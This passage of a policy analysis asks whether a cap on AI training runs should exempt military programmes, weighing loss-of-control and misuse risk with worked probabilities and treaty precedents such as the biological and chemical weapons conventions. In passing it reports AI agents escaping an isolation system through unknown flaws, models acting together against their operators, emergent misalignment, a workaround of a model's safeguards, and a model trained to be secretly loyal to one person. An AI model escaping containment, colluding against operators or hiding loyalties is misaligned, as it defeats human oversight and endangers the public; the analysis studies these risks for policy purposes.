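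The model gives less support to the idea that secrecy makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually increases the danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind will take less care over safety to stay ahead. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if nobody knows anyone's skill, 50% if each team knows only its own, and 52% if everyone knows everything. An exempt programme that hid its progress would be closest to the 50% case, so the risk would be almost the same as with full openness. When enmity and μ are both low, openness can be safer than secrecy.

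In that model, however, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This resembles the two-state game, in which governments give up exemptions once they think their own programmes are dangerous enough.

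Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time. The longer a firm can hide them, the harder it is to sustain restraint, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They study companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model seems closer to a treaty that lasts for years, in which each side watches the other and can change its mind, so it is the better guide to how a secret exempt programme would affect restraint.

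People also seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose a fast but unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A ministry that cannot see a rival's programme may wrongly assume it is behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

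If rivals responded by starting more exempt runs, they would undo much of the cap's benefit under independent risks. Going from two exempt runs to six would raise the risk from 4.0% to 11.4%. Under common-cause failure, the risk would hardly change, because two runs already bring it close to its maximum.

### Training a model to attack

Military models might also be more dangerous because of what they learn. Dung and Mai describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained language models on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. A ministry that trained a model to break into computers or deceive an enemy might cause something similar without intending to.

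That is far from certain. Writing insecure code differs from attacking a target under orders, and the experiment did not involve military models. Dung and Mai think developers could probably guard against the effect by detecting and altering the patterns inside a model that produce it.

The dispute over Claude suggested that some safeguards stop a model from doing what an army wants. OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to measure what its models could do in a cyberattack. A military cyber unit might need to relax them every day on a model with access to real networks.

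If the risks were independent, each exempt run would have to be much more dangerous to cancel the benefit of a cap. Two exempt runs would each need a risk of about 11.4%, nearly six times the original 2%, to match the combined risk of the 12 runs they replaced.

### Could a few military programmes be safer?

Defenders of an exemption can reply that armed forces know how to protect dangerous things. A military site can have guards, vetted staff and computers with no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service, and a fully disconnected site would not have had that route. If such precautions reduced the chance of disaster in each run from 90% to 10%, the risk from two exempt runs with a shared flaw would fall from 19.8% to 3.8%.

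This is a serious objection, because it applies even if alignment methods fail everywhere. But military security is mostly designed to keep out spies and thieves, and containing a capable model is a different task. OpenAI had tested its isolation system too, and the agents defeated it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. A disconnected model is also less useful, so a ministry that had paid half a billion dollars for one would want to give it current intelligence and let it act on the results. Military laboratories have also had accidents with other dangerous materials.

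Public programmes might also be under less commercial pressure. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for the cost of making a system safe, plus any loss of performance. Two techniques they examined share few weaknesses with standard methods but have a high safety tax. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into simpler ones for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai suggest that well-funded public projects could afford to develop such methods, while private laboratories would fear falling behind.

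An exempt programme would be less likely to share everyone else's flaw if it used a different training method, but a defence ministry is unlikely to use one. It may face as much pressure from rivals as a company does from competitors, and it would probably hire the same companies to train its models in the usual way.

Another argument for accepting the exemption is that fewer runs would give researchers more time to improve alignment, but this depends on the risks of the runs being independent. If exempt programmes carried out two runs a year, the 12 runs in the example would take six years. With independent risks, researchers would have most of that time before the danger built up. Under common-cause failure, the first two runs would bring nearly all of the danger within a year. The cap would then delay the companies but give researchers no extra time before the exempt programmes reached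 the dangerous level.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a complete cap might not hold forever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

Exempt programmes might also lag behind companies, as they appear to now. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a project that is behind adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the most advanced project. The same could be true of a military programme that was still catching up with existing civilian AI models. Once the programme passed the cap, it would be ahead of every company that obeyed it, and its earlier lag would offer no protection. How soon it passed the cap would depend on how many of the companies' engineers it could hire.

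### Doubts about the danger itself

Some scholars doubt that loss of control is a near risk, though Rendall and colleagues, who discuss several of them, disagree. The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by assumption, people cannot yet conceive of it. Others point out that even brilliant inventions take time to procure and produce. In a 2023 review of the evidence on AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes, Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

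Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion, and researchers can be wrong about their own field. The July incident is firmer evidence that models can act together against their operators' wishes, but breaking into a company falls far short of escaping human control for good.

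These doubts weaken the case for the cap as much as the case against exemptions. If each run had only a 0.1% chance of disaster, 12 independent runs would carry a total risk of about 1.2%, and two would carry about 0.2%. A government that believed this would see little harm in an exemption, but it would also have little reason to want a cap to prevent loss of control.

As in the two-state game, the governments that thought the risk was lowest would be most eager to use an exemption. The officials in charge of the largest training runs would then tend to be those who least expected anything to go wrong.

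## What would an exemption do to a limit meant to prevent misuse?

A defence exemption would probably do less damage to a cap meant to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, because misuse requires a malicious person with access to a model. Companies sell access to almost anyone, but a defence ministry can vet each user and record what they do.

The states most likely to use an exemption already have other means of causing mass harm. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a model that could help design a pathogen would add little to the harm either could do to an enemy, but it might turn a small group with no laboratory experience into a serious threat. A government also has a territory and population that its victims can retaliate against, which gives it reasons for restraint that a terrorist group may lack.

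This second argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which states routinely carry out with little retaliation. It is also weaker under a low cap, which even some governments without weapons of mass destruction could afford to exceed.

### Counting dangerous users

Suppose a company offers a model to 100 million people, and one in 10 million of them is both malicious and able to cause a disaster with it. The model would then have 10 dangerous users. If a cap stops the company from training the model, but a defence ministry trains it under an exemption and lets 10,000 cleared staff use it, then at the same rate there would be about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the staff is dangerous.

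The model might also leak to the public. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the leak adds 5% of 10, or 0.5 dangerous users on average. The exemption therefore keeps about 5% of the risk the cap was meant to remove. These numbers are invented, but in this example the leak adds far more risk than the staff do. Even if cleared staff were 100 times as likely to be dangerous as ordinary users, perhaps because foreign spies target them, they would add only 0.1 dangerous users.

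| Chance of a leak each year | Average dangerous users in the first year | Share of the risk kept | Chance of a leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 2 | 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 5 | 50% | 99.9% |

The last column matters because nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. With a 5% yearly chance of a leak, the exemption leaves 5% of the risk in place in the first year but about 24% on average over ten years. The ten-year average assumes that a leaked model stays as dangerous as it was at first. Software makers would fix many of the flaws it could find, but a cap would also hold back the newer civilian models that could help them.

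The example also assumes that companies do nothing to stop malicious customers. If their safeguards stopped 90% of them, one dangerous user would remain instead of 10. A leaked copy would have no effective safeguards, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to comply with harmful requests and run it without the company's filters. The ministry's model would still add 0.5 dangerous users, so the exemption would then keep about half of the risk. If the company's own model also had a 5% chance of leaking, the exemption would keep about a third.

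The original figure of 5% fits better if, without a cap, a company would publish its weights for anyone to download. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* warns that Chinese companies, which tend to publish their weights, could spread dangerous capabilities to non-state actors by doing so. A cap would do the most good against such releases, and a defence ministry has no reason to publish its model.

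### Restricting access without restricting training

AI companies tried something similar in 2026 by training models that were unusually good at cyberattacks and then limiting who could use them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Through *Project Glasswing*, it first gave access for defensive use to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

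Anthropic has since sold the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

A test of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much access rules can change what a model will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the test, in which the model attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each.

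| Who the safeguards were set for | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Vetted defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Approved teams that simulate attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Anthropic ran this test itself, and the results do not show how well the blocks would withstand an attacker trying to get around them.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers got these functions first, including the US government, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI tested the public version with requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the previous model. The model therefore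 failed to refuse about one request in 12, although OpenAI also has other filters.

These releases support the claim that limiting access can reduce misuse without limiting training. But they also weaken the case for a training cap aimed at misuse, since a government could instead require all companies to restrict access. A cap low enough to prevent Mythos would also have denied Project Glasswing's partners the model's help in finding software vulnerabilities. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

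### Where the restrictions failed

A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that information from a data leak at another company helped them guess where the model was online. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic told TechRadar that it had no evidence of access beyond a vendor's environment.

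The group stole access to the model, not its weights. A company can cut off stolen access, so this kind of breach is much less dangerous than the public leak in the example. But the breach still took less than a day, and a criminal gang could have used the same route.

A reported way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, apparently prompted the US export controls in June. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. But it suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to such workarounds.

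Groups with restricted access also tend to grow. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and opened its programme to new applicants in October. In November, OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for authorised security research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that a select group of approved customers got it first and that OpenAI planned to extend it to all customers in the same access tier within weeks.

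A ministry doesn't need to sell its model, but its allies may want it. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European governments pressing Washington for access to Mythos. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase to a million cleared users would add only 0.1 dangerous users. The greater danger is a leak, because each additional contractor, base or ally is another place where one could happen.

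### Theft and leaks from state programmes

Intelligence agencies have lost control of dangerous software before. The NSA developed EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments.

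An insider caused a similar loss at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave a large collection of the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing material about them in March 2017. Insiders can also cause harm without leaking anything. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

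The two losses of hacking tools give a very rough check on the 5% figure. If two agencies each suffered one such loss in ten years, the rate would be 10% per agency per year. This probably overstates the usual risk, because it counts only agencies already known to have had a leak. But it leaves out thefts by foreign spies who kept what they stole to themselves.

A large model is harder to steal than EternalBlue, which was small enough to email. A model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, so if a site limits how fast data can leave, its staff may notice the theft before it is complete. The thief would also need expensive chips to run the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company added stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of models like Astra during development. A ministry could do the same.

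The risk of a leak also depends on how many copies of the model exist. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A ministry could avoid that risk by keeping its model in one data centre and letting staff use it remotely. That would be harder if the armed forces wanted copies on ships and at overseas bases, where connections are unreliable.

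Attackers will also have better tools. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US official's account that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. According to Stanciuc, this took only hours. The result is partly reassuring, because the government had authorised the test and could then repair the flaws. But it also shows that classified networks, where an exempt programme would probably keep its model, had flaws that an AI model could find quickly.

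An exempt programme might also leave everyone else's software less secure. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. A more capable model would find such flaws much faster, and an intelligence agency would want to keep some of them secret for espionage. Anyone who stole the agency's list could attack the same systems. Project Glasswing's members, by contrast, were looking for flaws in order to fix them.

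### When governments are the ones misusing AI

The worst attacks with EternalBlue came from states. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, a more destructive attack in June 2017 that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage. Counting the malicious individuals among a model's users leaves out this kind of danger, because a cyber unit whose members are all loyal, sane and carefully vetted may still use a model to shut down another country's hospitals if its government orders it to.

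Governments could also use large models against their own people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch about 16 million people, and it still could not read everyone's letters. A model could read every message in a country and pick out likely dissidents with a small fraction of that staff. Police in Xinjiang, China, have already used a computer system that combines personal data and flags people for investigation. That system is much less capable than current general-purpose models, so even a cap without exemptions would leave governments with many tools of repression. An exemption would help them most with work that smaller models do badly.

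The most serious form of misuse by a state is an illegal seizure of power. Coup leaders have usually needed many soldiers and officials to obey them, and some may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet troops did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Coup leaders would need fewer people if AI systems could plan operations, run surveillance and control weapons. A small group with the only copy of a very capable model could also outmanoeuvre courts, legislators and rival parts of the armed forces. Someone inside the programme might even train the model to be secretly loyal to one person.

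Nobody has carried out such a coup, and current models may not be capable or reliable enough to make one possible. But the strict secrecy and small number of users that protect an exempt model from terrorists would make this danger worse, because fewer people could notice a plot or refuse to take part.

If drafters mainly want to prevent misuse by governments, a defence exemption frees those the cap was mainly meant to restrain. The next table shows what happens if they want to prevent misuse by both governments and others. It assumes that 5% of the risk from everyone else remains under the exemption. In the middle column, governments do as much harm as they would without a cap. In the last column, they do twice as much, because nobody else has a model that can match theirs.

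| Share of misuse risk that comes from governments | Total risk kept if their harm is unchanged | Total risk kept if their harm doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% | 44% |
| 50% | 53% | 103% |
| 100% | 100% | 200% |

In the third row, a cap with an exemption can be slightly worse than no cap. The doubling is an assumption, and it would be too high if rival states' exempt programmes could defend against each other. But rivalry abroad would do little to protect citizens from their own government.

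Defenders of an exemption can point out that armed forces also prevent misuse. An agency with a powerful model could use it to detect terrorist plots or protect power stations, and a democracy might need one to deter a less scrupulous rival. These benefits could outweigh the harm in a country with effective courts and legislative oversight. But a treaty would give the same exemption to every party, including governments that lack such courts and oversight.

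### How the two aims compare

In the earlier example of losing control, exempting two programmes left about 18% of the risk if their risks were independent and 99% if they shared a flaw. For misuse by people outside government, exempting two programmes that each had a 5% yearly chance of leaking would leave about 10% of the risk in the first year. An exemption is therefore easier to defend for a cap aimed at criminals and terrorists, especially if unreliable alignment methods would make every project fail together.

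The gap is smaller if leaks are more likely. If each programme had a 10% chance of leaking each year, the exemption would keep about 19% of the misuse risk, roughly the same as for loss of control with independent risks. A longer period has a similar effect, since even at 5% a year there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two models leaks within ten years.

For misuse by governments, the comparison reverses unless a shared flaw makes loss of control very likely. The exemption would leave in place all of the risk of misuse by the governments that use it, and might increase that risk, even if their models never leaked.

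## What happened when other agreements exempted military activity?

The earlier examples use invented probabilities, so they cannot show how exemptions have worked in practice. Governments have written military exemptions into agreements on the climate, nuclear material and dangerous germs. The treaty on chemical weapons is stricter, giving armed forces only a small allowance that is subject to inspection.

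| Agreement | What armed forces may still do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Leave some fuel used abroad out of national limits | Governments report on themselves |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Keep germs and toxins for protective purposes | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Make small amounts of banned chemicals for protective purposes | International inspectors |
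| Standard nuclear safeguards agreement, 1972 | Take submarine fuel out of inspection | Inspectors learn the total quantity but do not check the fuel in use |
| US funding pause on risky virus research, 2014 | Continue research that is urgent for national security | The agency that pays for the research |

### Military emissions

Greenhouse gases are the simplest case because their harm adds up. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a tank does as much damage as a tonne from a lorry, and no single source could cause dangerous warming.

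The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for industrialised countries. Its negotiators originally meant to count military emissions, but the United States successfully pushed to exempt them, according to Scientific American. Researchers at Durham University describe a blanket exemption, while McFarlane and Volcovici, writing for Reuters, describe a narrower one covering military emissions abroad. The narrower description fits the official decision better. The decision excluded fuel for international flights and shipping from national totals, along with emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Fuel that an army burned at home was still supposed to count.

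John Kerry, then a senator, praised the US negotiators for "a terrific job", but the United States never ratified the protocol, despite the exemption. Like the slow ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention, this suggests that a defence exemption may not be enough to win over a reluctant government.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed the exemption but made reporting military emissions voluntary. CEOBS's *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025), a briefing by a British group that studies the environmental effects of war, still described the data governments report as "wholly inadequate and inconsistent".

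The best-known estimate of the armed forces' share of global emissions comes from a report that CEOBS (2022) published with Scientists for Global Responsibility, and McFarlane and Volcovici give it as 5.5%. The estimate is rough because few armed forces publish good data. It also includes emissions from the factories that supply them, which count towards national totals like any other factory's, so the share that Kyoto left out was probably smaller.

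Suppose armed forces produce 5.5% of total emissions. If every country halved its civilian emissions and left its military emissions unchanged, the total would fall by about 47% instead of 50%. The exemption would make the reduction 5.5% smaller than if armed forces had made the same cut. That proportion would stay the same with deeper cuts, but armed forces would produce a growing share of the remaining emissions, reaching about 37% after a 90% cut in civilian emissions.

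### Biological weapons and the word "protective"

The Biological Weapons Convention has no general exemption for armed forces. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I, in the text published by NTI, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban is therefore not absolute, as ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains. An army may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the treaty does not specify how much anthrax a vaccine programme needs.

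An exemption based on purpose can cover work that closely resembles a weapons programme. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would spread its contents. US officials called this defensive because they wanted to know what they might have to defend against. A defence ministry could give the same reason for training a model to break into computer networks.

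The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have agreed to exchange yearly reports, which include information on their biodefence programmes, but no international body verifies them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention's support unit as having three full-time staff.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for administering the Biological Weapons Convention, but it broke the treaty. Wasil and colleagues report that its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced large stocks of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. The programme's true size became known only after two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

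The protective clause did not make any of this legal, but it meant that a military laboratory full of anthrax was not in itself proof of a violation. Without inspectors, other governments had no way to find out what the laboratory was doing. Wasil and colleagues blame the failure mainly on the lack of verification. That seems right, although the vague exemption would also have made inspections harder.

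Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the proposed protocol in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it did so because inspections might have exposed companies' confidential information and because US officials thought a country could still hide a large programme at sites it did not have to declare. Both objections would probably come up again in negotiations over AI data centres.

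### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) settled the question by working out where the victims had been. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and an official list of 68 dead. They excluded three people on the list whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

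Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which began at Compound 19 and ran south to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting that day. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. They estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram in total.

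They could not establish what had gone wrong. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the rest of the city. That estimate seems much too high, because about 1 to 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the strip fell ill, and the same rate across the whole city would have meant at most 24,000 cases.

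The secrecy worked for a long time. In 1980 Meselson himself doubted the American theory of an accident, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the contaminated meat explanation in the United States, and several of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible at the time. Independent investigators did not reach the city until 1992, 13 years after the release. Officials at Compound 19 said that in 1979 they had been working on a better anthrax vaccine, which the convention would have allowed.

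Of these cases, Sverdlovsk is the most similar to losing control of a military AI model. An accident in a secret programme killed civilians, though nobody intended to use the programme against them, and the authorities hid the cause from anyone who could have learned from it. Military discipline did not prevent the accident, which weakens the argument that armed forces can be trusted to contain dangerous things. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself, whereas an escaped model that could copy itself might be much harder to stop.

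### Chemical weapons and a small allowance

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds armed forces as fully as anyone else. Its definition of permitted purposes, published by India's national authority NACWC, includes protection against chemical weapons and military uses unrelated to them. An army may therefore use toxic rocket fuel and make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits the most dangerous substances, known as Schedule 1 chemicals. No country may hold more than one tonne of them in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

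| Where a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit | Declared and open to inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility | The national total of one tonne | Yes |
| One other site for protective purposes | 10 kilograms a year | Yes |
| Other sites for research, medicine or drug-making | 10 kilograms a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories for research, medicine or drug-making | Under 100 grams a year each | No |

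The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on Schedule 1 chemicals are stricter for defence work than for civilian work, the opposite of what the EU AI Act does. A university laboratory can make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without declaring it to the inspectors, but a defence laboratory must declare the same amount even if it is for testing gas masks. A country must also describe a new facility 180 days before it opens. Reaction vessels in the main facility can't be larger than 100 litres, so inspectors can check the equipment as well as the paperwork.

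Armed forces have accepted these inspections. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that international inspectors visited Britain's small-scale facility at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, in 2025 and left with no unresolved issues. Britain also sends them a yearly report on its chemical defence programme.

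The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the treaty's managed access rules, they can check a secret site while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms that they pick at random, but it must then find another way to show that the hidden items are harmless. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, which the accused country cannot refuse. OPCW (2025) reports that nobody requested one in 2024, and no country seems ever to have done so. Managed access therefore appears to be untested in the hardest case, a short-notice inspection of a military base whose owner has something to hide.

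By July 2023, the eight countries that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed all of their declared stocks in the most dangerous category, about 70,500 tonnes that armed forces already owned. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has also had serious failures. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, and inspectors were still trying to resolve gaps in its declarations in 2024. Inspections made it easier to show that Syria was cheating but could not stop it, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia protected Syria from punishment at the UN Security Council.

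The one-tonne allowance is safe largely because one tonne is far too little to fight a war with. The weapons that the eight countries destroyed weighed about 70,000 times as much. A training cap could copy the declarations and inspections, but an equally harmless allowance would be harder to find, because a single training run above the cap might cause a disaster.

### Submarine fuel

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most countries from building nuclear weapons but not from using nuclear reactors in warships. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these countries' nuclear material through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to show that none of it has gone into bombs. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have a much larger exemption, because the IAEA does not inspect their weapons programmes.

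Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a country remove fuel for military reactors from safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) explains that the paragraph's drafters had submarines in mind. The country must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The paragraph also requires the country to tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. But the agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

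Carlson (2021) points out that although the ban on nuclear weapons covers all of a country's nuclear material, the IAEA may be unable to verify that exempt reactor fuel has not gone into weapons. Philippe (2014) wrote that concern at the time centred on Brazil's submarine programme and Iran's interest in naval reactors.

The first real test may be AUKUS, a plan by the United States and Britain to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. A report of a Chinese-run event, circulated by the IAEA, says there is "no experience or track record" of taking fuel out of safeguards in this way. Another critical paper, which the IAEA circulated in 2024, puts the fuel at four tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for 160 bombs, while the event report puts it at about two tonnes or more. China opposes the plan, so both papers should be read with caution. Australia replies that the reactors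 will arrive sealed and that it has no plant that could turn their fuel into weapons material.

Paragraph 14 has apparently never been used, so the absence of known harm is little evidence that it is safe. It resembles a military exemption from a training cap meant to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. The danger with submarine reactor fuel is that someone could divert it to make a nuclear bomb, and the danger with an exempt model on a closed network is similarly that someone could steal it. But a thief can copy a model without removing the original, so counting what remains would not reveal the theft.

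### Military reactors and the safety conventions

The treaties on nuclear safety and security leave out armed forces more completely. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety applies only to civilian power plants on land. The 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material from theft covers material used for peaceful purposes, and its 2005 amendment expressly excludes military material and the sites that hold it.

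It is hard to tell how much harm these exclusions have done. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed five employees of the state nuclear company and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russia has never fully explained it. But the worst nuclear accident since the safety convention took effect, at Fukushima in 2011, happened in a civilian plant that the convention covered. The convention's rules are general and it has no inspectors, so extending it to military reactors might not have made them much safer.

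Governments were more willing to include armed forces when the rule only required them to warn their neighbours. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which they adopted months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including reactors on warships. Countries do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily. The convention is a useful precedent for sharing warnings about accidents with military AI, although governments agreed to it only after a disaster.

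### The US pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a virus more contagious or deadly, on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was a domestic funding rule rather than a treaty. Like a training cap, though, it restricted the creation of something dangerous, whereas most of the other rules restrict possession or use.

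According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the head of a funding agency could waive the pause for a project that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* adds that the agency head had to decide case by case. The head of the Department of Defense could therefore approve exceptions for experiments the department funded.

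Agencies did use the exception. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause in December 2017, its director, Francis Collins, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since allowed ten of them to go ahead. Five were on influenza and five on MERS. These seem to have been public health projects. There is no public record of an exception for national security, although a classified one might never have been disclosed.

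Nearly half of the paused projects received exceptions and resumed before the pause ended. This shows how quickly exceptions can become common when the agency that wants the research also decides whether it is urgent. A defence minister who could waive a training cap for the ministry's own models would be in the same position. The exceptions may have been justified, since some of the work aimed to develop treatments for MERS, which was killing people at the time, and no known outbreak came from an exempt project.

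### Why the type of harm matters

How much harm an exemption allows depends largely on whether the harm builds up from many sources or can come from just one. The next table compares military emissions with the earlier example, in which a training cap stops 10 of 12 dangerous runs and exempts the other two.

| Exempt activity | Share of the activity that is exempt | Share of the harm or risk that remains |
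|---|---|---|
| Armed forces' emissions, if civilian emissions end | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Two of 12 training runs, with independent risks | 17% | 18% |
| Two of 12 training runs, with a shared flaw | 17% | 99% |

If the risks from different AI systems are independent, exempting some systems leaves roughly their share of the total risk in place, as with emissions. A government could reasonably accept that to get a treaty. But the exempt share is almost no guide to the remaining danger if the systems have a flaw in common.

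Germs are closer to the last row. Less than a gram of anthrax killed 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and one escape of a contagious virus could start a pandemic no matter how many other laboratories had stopped their work. The Soviet programme also shows that one government can defeat much of a treaty's purpose while most other members obey it. This is probably the most relevant precedent for a cap meant to prevent governments from misusing AI.

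A small quantity of chemical weapons is more dangerous than a small quantity of emissions but less dangerous than a small quantity of germs. It can kill many people in a crowded place, but an army needs a large stock to use chemical weapons in a war, so a strict limit on quantity removes most of the military danger. Drafters of a training cap could use the same approach only if the danger of an exempt model also grew gradually with the compute used to train it. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly at some level of compute, a model slightly over the cap could be as dangerous as one far over it.

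### What these cases cannot prove

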